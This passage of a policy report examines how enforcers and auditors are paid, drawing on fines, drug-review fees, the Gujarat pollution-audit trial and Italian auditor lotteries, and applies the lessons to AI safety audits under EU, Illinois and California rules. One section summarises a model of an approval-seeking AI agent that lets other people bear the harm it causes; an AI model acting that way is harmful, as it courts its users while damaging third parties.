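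A revenue-seeking enforcer also has a reason to investigate the worst offences less. Makowsky and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Garoupa and Klerman (2002) that a government interested only in revenue prosecutes more minor crimes and fewer major ones than a government that cares about public welfare. Prosecuting major crimes deters them, which ends the income from them. Similarly, the agency in the earlier inspection model announced a rate just low enough to keep developers violating.

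Some police departments depend heavily on fines and forfeitures. In 2012 they equalled 15 per cent of the average department's operating expenses, and more than 90 per cent in one department in a hundred. In the small town of Refugio, Texas, an officer found $2.8 million in cash during a highway stop in 2002, and the department's forfeitures in 2003 were more than three times its annual budget. A court later sent its former chief to prison for spending the money recklessly. A regulator funded by fines on the few leading AI developers would have a similarly irregular income.

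### Drug-approval fees and deadlines

Fee funding avoids some of these problems because the money does not depend on finding violations. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a fee when they apply for approval of a new drug, whether or not the agency approves it. In return, the agency commits to finishing most reviews by set deadlines. Congress has to renew the arrangement periodically.

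The test applied to the other schemes is whether the enforcer would keep the money if it stopped looking for problems. The FDA would keep the fee even if a reviewer stopped looking, but missing deadlines puts the arrangement at risk. The fee therefore pays for reviewers, as a flat grant would, while the deadline rewards speed.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that FDA approvals bunched in the weeks just before review deadlines, and that drugs approved then had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. One interpretation is that reviewers cut short their examination of difficult cases. FDA staff disputed the data and the conclusion. Drugs were not randomly assigned to approval dates, so those that reached the deadline may have been harder to judge from the start.

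Other evidence is more favourable to the fees. Berndt and colleagues (2005) compared drugs approved before and after the act and found that approval became much faster, with no significant increase in safety withdrawals. The two findings are compatible, because extra reviewers could make the average review both faster and better while the deadline harms the few reviews that need more time. Safety withdrawals are also rare, so a study can easily miss a moderate change in how many occur.

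A fee that AI developers pay for every evaluation can fund specialists without rewarding a favourable result. But evaluators usually work against a launch date, and if they must finish by a fixed date, the open-ended search for dangerous behaviour is the easiest part to shorten. A regulator could keep the fee and remove that pressure by pausing the deadline whenever a test result needs further investigation.

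### Why salaries replaced bounties

Governments once routinely paid enforcers by results. Khan and colleagues note that states from the Roman empire to the French monarchy sold the right to collect taxes to "tax farmers", who kept some or all of what they collected. In the nineteenth century, American states hired "tax ferrets", who earned large rewards for finding undeclared property. Such officials were unpopular, and most of the world has moved to salaries.

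Parrillo (2013) gives the fullest account of the American change in *Against the Profit Motive*. He distinguishes fees that people paid officials for services they wanted, such as a land title, from bounties that officials earned by acting against people, such as a share of a fine. Fees made officials eager to please the people who paid them, sometimes at the public's expense. Legislators adopted bounties to get unpopular laws enforced, and officials responded by pursuing technical breaches and treating the public as targets.

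On Parrillo's account, legislators came to see bounties as self-defeating. A modern state cannot watch everyone, so it depends on most people obeying the law voluntarily, and people are less willing to do that when they believe the official is after their money. By switching to salaries, legislators accepted somewhat less zealous enforcement in exchange for more public trust. Models in which a developer complies only when the expected punishment exceeds the cost of complying leave out this drawback of bounties.

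The history doesn't show the effect of pay alone, because American government changed in many other ways over the same period. The Punjab trial found little extra resentment among taxpayers, but it lasted only two years, and Khan and colleagues accept that resentment might take longer to build. Resentment may do more harm to AI regulators than to tax collectors, because AI regulators rely on developers to hand over test results and report incidents, and on company safety staff to speak openly. If a regulator earned a share of each fine, a developer's lawyer would probably tell those staff to say as little as possible.

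### More inspections without a reward

If rewards for results distort enforcement, a government could pay for more inspections instead. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested this with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. They randomly chose a group of factories to receive extra pollution inspections, while the rest received the usual number. Inspectors earned nothing extra for finding violations. A separate trial in Gujarat changed how private auditors were paid.

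The treated factories received far more inspections but complied only slightly more often. Duflo and her colleagues attribute this mainly to the choice of targets. The extra inspections went to factories at random, whereas the regulator normally concentrated on the plants it suspected of polluting most, so the random visits found fewer extreme violators. The researchers estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution considerably more than the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about pollution.

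Subsidising checks may not deter violations if few checks lead to punishment. In the model of Alalawi and colleagues, a subsidy for checks in a random 40 per cent of encounters deterred every developer, because every check of a violator led to a punishment larger than the cost of complying. If only one in five of those checks led to that punishment, the expected punishment would fall from 0.6 to 0.12, below the compliance cost of 0.5, and developers would go on violating the rules even if every subsidised check took place.

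AI regulators would have trouble meeting that condition. Most checks find nothing when violations are rare, a check can miss violations that are hard to see, and a contested finding may not lead to a penalty. Better tests and clearer legal standards would make each check more useful, whereas a larger subsidy would only pay for more checks.

Despite Gujarat's result, an AI regulator would have reason to choose a small share of its checks at random. Gujarat's inspectors had years of experience with factories and could often guess which were the dirtiest. An AI regulator has few past cases to learn from and might simply suspect whichever developers have been in the news. A captured regulator with full discretion could also avoid the company it most needs to inspect. These random checks would limit that risk and show the regulator what it has been missing, while leaving most of its budget for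 the systems that look most dangerous.

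## What happened when auditors' pay was changed

A second trial ran in Gujarat at the same time as the extra inspections. It changed how private auditors were paid, whereas the extra inspections left inspectors' pay unchanged. These auditors measure a factory's pollution and report it to the state pollution board, which decides whether to punish the factory. The trial therefore tests how to get honest information to a regulator, not what the regulator does with it.

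### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor had to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample the air and water, and send its report to the factory and the board. On paper, an audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the board could withdraw the certification of any auditor that filed false reports.

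Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that nobody involved trusted the audit results. Auditors and factories told them that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Factories that kept the old system during the trial and reported a payment paid 24,000 rupees on average. The researchers estimated that travel, sampling and laboratory analysis cost about 26,000 rupees, so an auditor who was paid the average price and took every measurement would have lost money.

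The three-year limit did not solve the problem, because a reputation for leniency could still help an auditor win the next client. The board gave most reports only a cursory review. Factory owners asked the court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board never followed up on them, but they lost.

### The four changes

The trial covered all 473 factories subject to this kind of audit around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. In 233 of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the board changed the system for 2009 and 2010:

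- Random assignment: the researchers drew an auditor for each factory, which had to accept it.
- A fixed fee from a central pool: the auditor received 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever it reported. This was enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Back-checks: staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the auditors' readings. They tested for the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days later. The colleges could not audit this class of factory themselves, so they were not competing for the work.
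- Pay for accuracy, in the second year only: the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

The other 240 factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured some of these factories, without warning the auditors that this could happen.

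### Fewer false reports and less pollution

The table shows the share of pollution readings within the legal limit at the end of the second year, calculated from the paper's estimates.

| | Auditors reported | Back-checks found |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% |
| New system | 67% | 62% |

False reports of compliance fell from 29 per cent of readings under the old system to about 5 per cent under the new one. Under the old system, auditors tended to report figures just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. For particulate matter, the soot and dust in factory smoke, 73 per cent of their readings were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. Back-checks found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent above the limit. Under the new system, auditors still put 39 per cent of readings in that range, while back-checks found 14 per cent there.

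In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system. The auditors therefore did not need to become more skilled, and the difference can't be explained by the new system attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. J-PAL, the research network they belong to, gives the fall as 28 per cent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could be due to chance. The average fall depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. Capping the highest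 readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the factories that cleaned up were the dirtiest. The board's penalties probably explain this, since a factory slightly over the limit risked little from an honest audit. The board threatened closure or cut off power and water in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent when it was over ten times the limit.

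The researchers estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, but they describe these figures as far from definitive.

### Which change made auditors more honest

The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced the first three together and had too few factories to test them separately. The 80 per cent fall in false reports was measured in the second year, when the bonus was also in place. But auditors under the new system already reported higher pollution in the first season, so the first three changes had some effect without the bonus.

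The evidence for the bonus is weaker. When it began, reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group, after falling through the first year. Duflo and colleagues read this as a sign that the bonus itself had an effect. They acknowledge that the comparison is not experimental and assumes nothing else changed at that moment, but two other things did. The researchers showed auditors how the formula would have scored their first-year readings, which told them how closely they were being monitored. They also drew a new set of auditors from those who volunteered for the second year.

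The next table uses the paper's figures to compare what an honest auditor and one that invents its readings have left from each fee, in rupees, before office costs. It assumes that in the second year the honest auditor ranks in the most accurate half and the other ranks in the bottom quarter.

| | If it takes the measurements | If it invents them |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | −2,000 | 24,000 |
| New system, first year | 19,000 | 45,000 |
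| New system, second year | 26,500 | 35,000 |

The higher fee made honest work affordable, but inventing readings still saved 26,000 rupees in the first year. The bonus reduced that advantage to 8,500 rupees. If these averages are roughly right, pay alone does not explain why most auditors became honest. They probably also feared losing future work, since the board could withdraw their certification and now had evidence from back-checks. In the second year, a one-in-three chance of losing the next year's audits would have been enough to make honesty the better choice. Some auditors had below-average measuring costs and may have earned more by being honest even before counting future work.

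The four changes also addressed different failures. Random assignment and the central pool worked against capture, because a factory could no longer reward a lenient auditor with repeat business. It could still offer a bribe, but back-checks raised the amount it would have to pay. The adequate fee and the back-checks worked against passivity, since an auditor with no loyalty to the factory can still save money by staying at home. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part needs the others. With back-checks but no random assignment, for example, a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients.

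### How this compares with the vigilant incentive

Gujarat's second-year scheme resembles the vigilant incentive that Bova and colleagues proposed. Under both, the checker gets paid whether or not it finds a violation, but loses some or all of that pay if a second check proves it wrong.

| | Vigilant incentive | Gujarat, second year |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for an accurate report of compliance | full payment | full fee |
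| What reduces pay | missing a violation | readings that differ from the back-checks |
| Size of the loss | the whole payment | up to a third of the fee, and perhaps certification |
| Who finds errors | a monitor that discovers every miss | colleges that re-measure a fifth of readings |
| Who chooses the checker | the company | a lottery |

The second row matters most when everyone complies. Under the vigilant incentive, a regulator that stops looking once that happens still keeps its payment. In Gujarat, however, an auditor had to report a reading. If a clean factory emitted a third of the legal limit and the auditor invented a reading of 90 per cent of the limit, the back-check would expose the invention even though both figures were legal. Auditors under the old system seem to have made this kind of error. Back-checks found more very low readings than the auditors reported, probably because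 it was cheaper for auditors to report a figure just under the limit than to document a very low one.

Back-checking the numbers auditors report can therefore keep them doing the work even when there are no violations to find. An AI regulator could get some of the same benefit by requiring auditors to report how often a model failed each test, not just whether it passed. This would work less well if auditors learned which figures were typical and copied them.

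Paying auditors for accuracy, unlike rewarding them for catching violations, also gives them no reason to exaggerate violations. But the Gujarat formula averaged positive and negative differences together across pollutants, so overstating one pollutant could offset understating another.

Checking a fifth of readings was enough to catch auditors that habitually invented them. The chance that the colleges would re-measure none of an auditor's ten readings was only 11 per cent, and the score from these checks affected the auditor's pay for every audit. A single false reading, however, had only a one in five chance of being re-measured. Missing an isolated false report is a greater concern in AI, where an auditor might be honest with most clients and do one favour for the largest.

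### The part that Gujarat left out

The pollution board approved the reforms in 2012 and, after the court agreed, introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. Software now draws the auditors, so neither they nor the board's staff can influence who audits whom. But according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the board had still not introduced on-site back-checks four years later. Officials examined the audit reports themselves instead. (3ie is an organisation that funds evaluations of development policies, including this one.)

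A former official told 3ie that the board had taken up only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. No official explained the delay, but 3ie suggests it may have been caused by a lack of staff or money, or by the influence of existing auditors. J-PAL's account, updated in 2022, describes the random assignment and the fixed price but does not mention back-checks.

Without back-checks, an auditor in Gujarat can skip the measurements, save about 26,000 rupees at the trial's prices and still collect its fee, as long as its report looks plausible. The reform should still limit capture, because the factory can't reward a lenient auditor by rehiring it, but it does much less to prevent passivity. Neither J-PAL nor 3ie gives figures for the accuracy of audits since 2015, and the 80 per cent fall in the trial is not a reliable guide because the board adopted only part of the package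 that fall depended on.

Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on similar schemes but did not adopt them. Unlike Gujarat, they had no system of private auditors to reform.

### A lottery for auditors in Italian towns

Random assignment can help even when pay stays the same. Every Italian municipality needs a professional auditor to approve its accounts, and until 2012 the mayor in effect chose the auditor. Auditors served three-year terms, and the mayor's majority on the council could reappoint them for a second. In 2011, during the European debt crisis, the national government replaced this choice with a lottery. It kept the rules on auditors' fees, which gave mayors little discretion.

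Each town switched to the lottery when its auditor's term ended, between late 2012 and 2015. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) compared towns that switched early with towns that had yet to switch, in a sample of 5,603. The switch dates depended on old appointment cycles that mayors couldn't change, so the comparison is fairly convincing even though it wasn't an experiment.

After the switch, towns spent 9 per cent more on repaying debt, and their net budget surplus rose by 8 per cent. They did not cut spending, but their revenue from the local property tax rose by more than 20 per cent, mainly because they taxed property that had previously escaped the tax. Mayors may have tolerated that escape to keep voters happy.

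The lottery changed auditors' incentives by almost ending reappointment. The share of auditors who got a second term fell from 57 per cent before the reform to 1 per cent afterwards. Vannutelli found larger effects in towns where the outgoing auditor was in a first term, and so could still hope for reappointment, than in towns where the auditor was in a second term. She treats this as suggestive evidence that the hope of reappointment had made auditors lenient.

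The improvement also had other causes. The share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31 per cent to under 1 per cent, and the gains came from towns whose new auditor lived at least an hour away. In small towns, newcomers to municipal auditing accounted for most of the effect. Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, which are a less direct outcome than the accuracy of audits measured in Gujarat.

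Both before and after the reform, Italian auditors sent their reports to the National Court of Auditors, which could begin proceedings against a town. The Italian evidence therefore doesn't show that a lottery would work if nobody reviewed the auditors' reports. The reform was partly reversed in December 2019, when large municipalities regained the right to choose the heads of their audit committees.

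### Checkers that customers can leave

Vehicle emissions tests show what can happen when customers can still choose their inspector. Most American states that require these tests use private garages, and a driver whose car fails can go elsewhere next time. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Garages with more competitors passed cars more often, and customers whose cars failed were less likely to return to the same garage.

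This association is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial because the areas where garages cluster may differ in other ways. It does fit the theory that competition encourages illegal leniency, which the researchers argue is especially likely when garages can't compete freely on price. A government that fixed the fee for AI audits but let developers choose the auditor could create the same problem, since auditors would have one less legitimate way to attract clients. Gujarat avoided this by both fixing the fee and removing the choice of auditor.

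Credit ratings raise a similar concern because the company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of this conflict of interest. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt, and found that its surveillance team judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. Neither study tested a change in who paid, so they are better evidence that the conflict affects ratings than that any particular reform would fix it.

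Governments have rarely limited companies' control over who audits them. After the American accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former SEC chairmen supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the proposal. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited company hired its own auditor. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that current plans for private AI verifiers would typically let developers do the same.

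### Back-checking an AI evaluation

Re-measuring a factory's pollution in Gujarat would cost only around $500, based on the trial's cost estimates, and any college with the right equipment should get roughly the same answer. Frontier AI evaluations are more expensive to repeat, and their results are harder to reproduce.

The invented inspectorate from the beginning of this report has $20 million a year, and each examination costs $2 million. If it repeated one in five examinations in full, it could afford about eight examinations and one or two repeats. An auditor that evaluated two models a year would have only a 36 per cent chance of being back-checked that year, whereas an auditor in Gujarat with a dozen factories could be almost certain of it. To compensate, the inspectorate would have to impose larger penalties, or back-check a larger share of examinations and examine fewer models.

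The back-checker would also need the same version of the model, with the same settings and tools. Developers can update or withdraw a model within weeks, so the rules would have to require them to keep a copy available until the back-check period ended.

Even then, two honest auditors could disagree. Suppose that a model behaves dangerously once in every 1,000 attempts and that each auditor makes 1,000 attempts. Each has a 37 per cent chance of missing the behaviour. In 23 per cent of back-checks, the first auditor will find nothing and the second will find the behaviour, so the first will appear to have missed a violation. If auditors lost their whole payment each time this happened, many careful firms would leave the market. With 5,000 attempts each, the chance of this falls below 1 per cent, but the testing costs five times as much.

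Gujarat reduced the effect of chance by scoring each auditor on its average over many readings. An AI auditor that tests two models a year has too few results for that, unless the government scores it on hundreds of separate tests within each evaluation. Ranking auditors against each other, as the Gujarat bonus did, would also be less fair, because a quarter of them must always be in the bottom group, and if all were honest, luck would largely decide which ones.

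More attempts don't help when evaluators search in different places. Finding dangerous behaviour depends largely on an expert's judgement about what to try next, so a second expert may find something the first could not reasonably have been expected to look for. A regulator would need to decide whether the first search was careful enough, which is closer to judging medical negligence than to re-measuring smoke.

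A partial back-check would avoid some of these difficulties. The back-checker could rerun a random sample of the recorded tests, rescore some of the model's answers and compare the auditor's records with the developer's logs of computer use. This would cost far less than a new evaluation and would expose an auditor that invented its results, the main problem in Gujarat. It would still miss an auditor that ran only easy tests and avoided those the model might fail. To catch that, the government could fully repeat a few randomly chosen evaluations.

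Independent back-checkers may also be harder to find in AI. Gujarat's colleges could not compete with the auditors for clients, but Duflo and colleagues still warn that colleges and auditors might begin to collude over time. In a field with few qualified evaluators, the person checking an audit may compete with the firm that did it or hope to work there. Universities and government laboratories that accept no work from developers could fill the role if they can recruit people with the skills.

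## How AI safety overseers are paid today

From 2028, the largest AI developers operating in Illinois will need an annual independent safety audit, and each will choose and pay its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the reform. California and Connecticut are setting up their own systems of private checkers. The European Union and the United Kingdom rely more on public bodies funded with public money.

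All of these overseers earn their basic income even when everyone complies, so they don't face the problem that makes rewards for catching violations fail in that case. But most would lose little or nothing if they stopped checking.

| Overseer | Who pays | Who chooses it | Income when all developers comply | Loss after a missed violation | Who might find the miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | EU public funds | EU law | full budget | none automatically | outside researchers, or an accident |
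| UK AI Security Institute | UK taxpayers | the government | full grant | none automatically | other evaluators, or an accident |
| Illinois auditor | the developer | the developer | full fee | no set penalty, perhaps future clients | state officials reading a redacted report, or employees |
| California verifier or auditor | the company it assesses | that company | full fee | its state designation or registration, if the state finds misconduct | members of the public who complain, or the state agency |
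| Connecticut verifier | usually the developer | usually the developer, from up to five | full fee | possibly its state approval | the department that runs the pilot |

### Public bodies

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2026. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act caps these fines at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Commission fines normally go into the EU's general budget, so the Office is funded by a flat grant and keeps none of the money. Its staff would also have to defend a large fine in court. Their motive for imposing one therefore has to come from legal duty, professional pride and political pressure.

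The EU also depends partly on private assessors, because its code of practice for general-purpose AI requires independent assessments in some situations. Many of these assessors are small organisations that can easily come to depend on money from the companies they evaluate, according to Tech Policy Press.

The UK's AI Security Institute has a public grant and no power to enforce anything. In the model of Alalawi and colleagues, its punishment, *u*, would be zero. However carefully the institute checks, a developer's only reason to comply is the publicity that a bad result might bring. The institute also can't force a developer to hand over an unreleased model. Even a developer that could never outbid the institute's funding could withhold access, so the institute risks losing that access if it publishes a harsh result.

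Illinois and New York both charge developers assessments to fund the administration of their AI laws, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Under the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the state's emergency management agency estimates its costs for the year and divides them, plus any deficit from earlier years, among large developers. If the agency spent less on checking, it should in principle collect less. This works like an enforcement subsidy equal to the cost of checking, so the agency gains nothing by either enforcing or shirking. Its main duties are to collect disclosures and risk summaries, review incident reports and publish a yearly report from 2029, and the bill does not require it to inspect developers' models.

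The Illinois attorney general has an incentive closer to a catch reward. Only that office can sue developers for the law's main penalties, and the money goes into a fund that the legislature created in the 1990s. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 90-0414* lets the attorney general spend the fund on enforcing any state law, subject to appropriation. A successful case can increase the office's budget, although legislators could offset the gain by cutting its ordinary funding, as American counties did to their police.

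A developer pays at most $1 million for a first violation and at most $3 million for a later one. Proving that a developer concealed a dangerous capability could cost the office more than the penalty. If every developer complies, the fund receives nothing from this law.

### The Illinois auditor

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). It is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026), and it covers those that earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

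The Senate's version has two safeguards against capture. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the audit's results. But a developer could still replace a strict auditor the next year, or keep a lenient one indefinitely. In Gujarat, auditors competed to be lenient even though the old rules limited how long they could stay to three years.

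The same clause seems to prevent a developer from paying its auditor more for finding faults. But it applies only to the developer's payments, so the state could still pay auditors a bonus for accuracy out of its own funds.

Suppose the auditor charges $1 million a year, and a careful audit costs it $800,000 while a cursory one costs $200,000. It gains $600,000 by doing the cursory audit. The penalties in the Senate's version fall only on developers, so the auditor's main risk is losing business. If outsiders have a one in twenty chance of discovering the poor work, a careful audit is more profitable only when discovery would cost the auditor more than $12 million, or twelve years of fees from this client.

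Outsiders would have some material for checking an audit. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. The report must describe the auditor's methods, name the people who did the work and disclose their conflicts of interest. The developer can remove passages to protect trade secrets or security, and a reviewer may need those passages most. The developer must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so someone could check the audit later, but nobody is required to.

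Employees could also expose a failure. The bill forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers or breaches of the law, and it gives those staff a state hotline to call. It does not offer them a share of the penalty, which the SEC does offer to people who report financial misconduct.

Another difficulty is that each developer writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, which include following that framework. This is mostly a governance audit, so an honest auditor could miss a danger that the framework never mentions. A back-checker also has much less to compare in a verdict of substantial compliance than in a pollution reading. An employee of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification, argues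 in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that developers need an independent "crash test" of the product itself.

Better pay for auditors would not fix the problem of small penalties. A developer that could save $2 million by skipping a safety test would still gain financially if it were certain to pay the maximum penalty for a first violation. But the state could charge several violations at once, and bad publicity might cost the developer more than the penalty. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum penalty is 600 times the state's maximum for a first violation.

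### Licences that California can withdraw

California approved two laws on private checkers on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, creates a state designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The Government Operations Agency must write the criteria by 1 January 2028. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows an IVO to accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses but, as in Illinois, forbids payment that depends on the result.

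Of these laws, SB 813 comes closest to a vigilant incentive because, unlike the Illinois bill, it specifies what an IVO can lose, which is its designation. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and must take into account false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's competence.

An IVO may not lose much if it loses its designation, because no developer has to hire an IVO. If someone sues a developer over harm from its system, a court can consider an audit that met the state's standards, but the audit does not settle the case. Suppose the designation adds $300,000 a year to an IVO's profit and the IVO expects to stay in business for ten years, making the designation worth about $3 million. If the IVO could gain $600,000 from a cursory assessment, it would have a reason to be careful only if the state would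 detect and punish more than one in five poor assessments. The law does not require the agency to repeat assessments. Each IVO sends the agency a yearly report on its methods, governance and sources of funding, which would help the agency notice a conflict of interest but not a missed danger.

The second law, AB 1405, will forbid anyone to sell certain AI audits without registering from 2029. The official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists removal from the register and referral to the attorney general as consequences of a violation. An auditor removed from the register could no longer sell those audits in California, a heavier penalty than losing a mark of quality. The public can report misconduct, and auditors may not punish employees who speak out, which matters because employees are the most likely to know that an audit was a sham.

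Lawmakers weakened one safeguard before passing the law. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The summary of the final law mentions such a ban only while the auditor is working on the audit, so a developer could apparently offer the auditor a job the day after the work ends.

Accounting firms are exempt from some of the new requirements if they meet certain conditions, and the state accountancy board investigates those that violate the law. If misconduct in an AI audit put a firm's accounting permit at risk, the firm would have far more to lose than a start-up that only does AI audits.

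### Pilots, pledges and federal plans

Connecticut's consumer-protection department will run a verification pilot and can approve up to five verifiers, according to the bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The pilot is part of SB 5, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes as a collection of targeted obligations instead of a single framework for high-risk AI. AI Frontiers reports that certification will help a company in court but won't fully shield it from liability. The department could learn a good deal by assigning some developers a verifier at random, letting others choose, and then re-testing a sample from both groups. With so few developers, though, it could detect only a large difference between the groups.

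Other arrangements are voluntary, such as the White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for outside auditors, but a company could dismiss its auditor or ignore the findings without breaking the law, though it would be breaking its commitment.

Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in the same month to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a company instead of visiting it for an audit. They can check more cheaply and may see warning signs that a yearly auditor would miss. But the company controls the building and the computers, and if it can end the arrangement at will, evaluators who report something damaging could lose their access, no matter who pays them. A law could remove that threat by letting an outside body appoint the evaluators and requiring the company to let them stay.

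The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers. If it passes with suitable audit rules, its terms could replace those in Illinois, because the state bill lets developers comply by following an equivalent federal law.

*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by the nonprofit Fathom, compares the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act with plans from Anthropic and OpenAI. It judges OpenAI's plan the weakest because developers would hire their own auditors without government licensing or rules on financial independence. Fathom is hardly neutral, since it helped develop the IVO model it prefers. That model has a similar weakness if developers can choose among the licensed verifiers.

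### The case for letting developers choose and pay

Supporters of private verification argue that developers understand their systems much better than legislators do, and that a detailed rule may be out of date before it takes effect. In their view, private verifiers work closer to the technology and can change a test within weeks, and competition would push them to find cheaper and better methods. A developer that chooses its own verifier can also pick one with experience of its kind of system and replace one that is slow or incompetent.

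They also point out that taxpayers need not fund the evaluations. That is largely true, but someone still has to supervise the verifiers. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If twenty auditors registered, each would have to pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year to cover that.

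Developers can pay for audits without choosing the auditor. Illinois will already collect money from developers to run its agency. It could add the cost of audits to the same assessment, pay auditors a fixed fee from the pooled money and assign them at random, much as Gujarat did. Taxpayers would pay no more than they will under the present law. Developers could no longer pick an auditor that suits them, but the state could limit the draw to auditors qualified for the system in question.

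An article in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act by comparing AI with other industries, noting that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. But those companies do hire their auditors, so the comparison supports outside verification without settling whether AI developers should choose their own verifiers.

### The case against

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in AI Frontiers that competition between verifiers will make them lenient, because developers can shop around. He compares verifiers with the credit-rating agencies, whose reputation collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis. The results from Gujarat and from American emissions tests are consistent with his argument. Weil accepts that verifiers have some reason to be rigorous, because they fear losing their licence or reputation, but he expects the pressure from developers to be stronger.

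Weil adds that licensing will not solve this, because a government that could reliably tell a good verification from a bad one would have little need to outsource the work. This overstates the capacity a government needs, since repeating a fifth of evaluations takes much less than carrying out all of them. If a full evaluation costs $2 million and ten take place in a year, repeating two would cost the government about $4 million, compared with $20 million for all ten. It would still need some staff as skilled as the verifiers and would have to protect them from political pressure, so Weil is right that a government that relies on private verification must still build its own expertise.

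Weil criticised SB 813 in July 2026, when he believed the bill had failed. The version he criticised would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met a private body's standards. Such protection gives developers a reason to do only what certification requires. The law California adopted in September doesn't include it, so that objection no longer applies, but the conflict of interest remains.

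### Whether customers would insist on honest checks

The supporters' favourite precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, a private certifier of electrical goods that manufacturers pay and consumers trust. Weil thinks it works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones a faulty toaster would hurt. They want a strict test, so manufacturers want one too. An AI system can do most of its harm to people who never bought or used it, for example by attacking another company's computers. Its customers then have less reason to care how reliable the certificate is.

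*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, June 2026) models one way such demand might still develop. Users choose between two AI agents. One seeks the user's approval and lets other people bear the harm it does. The other scores each possible action for harm before acting, so it takes longer and sometimes refuses. Users tell each other what happened and give some weight to harm that falls on others. Where conditions favour the second agent, it very probably takes over once adoption passes a critical level, but below that level users drift back to the first. A community that is too large may run out of a shared resource, such as patience or computing power, before adoption reaches the critical level.

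In this model the agent audits itself and there is no separate regulator to pay, so the result can't settle who should hire a verifier. But it does show how an audit can go wrong if its weights for different kinds of harm differ from the community's. Suppose the audit gives aggression a weight of 1 and deceit a weight of 0.1, and an action reduces aggression by 2 but increases deceit by 5. The audit score improves by 1.5, but users who weigh the two equally are worse off by 3. Once everyone has adopted the audited agent, nobody in the model switches back, even if the audit measures the wrong things.

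Real users could switch, but a certificate that the whole market relies on would be hard to replace, so it matters who decides what a passing result means. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would decide this under the federal draft and Anthropic's plan. Under OpenAI's plan, the centre would set only the audit method.

### An insurer in the verifier's place

Weil would instead make developers buy liability insurance. The insurer would pay for harm the developer causes, up to a limit, and could require safety measures as a condition of cover. He notes that Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when it misjudged a product.

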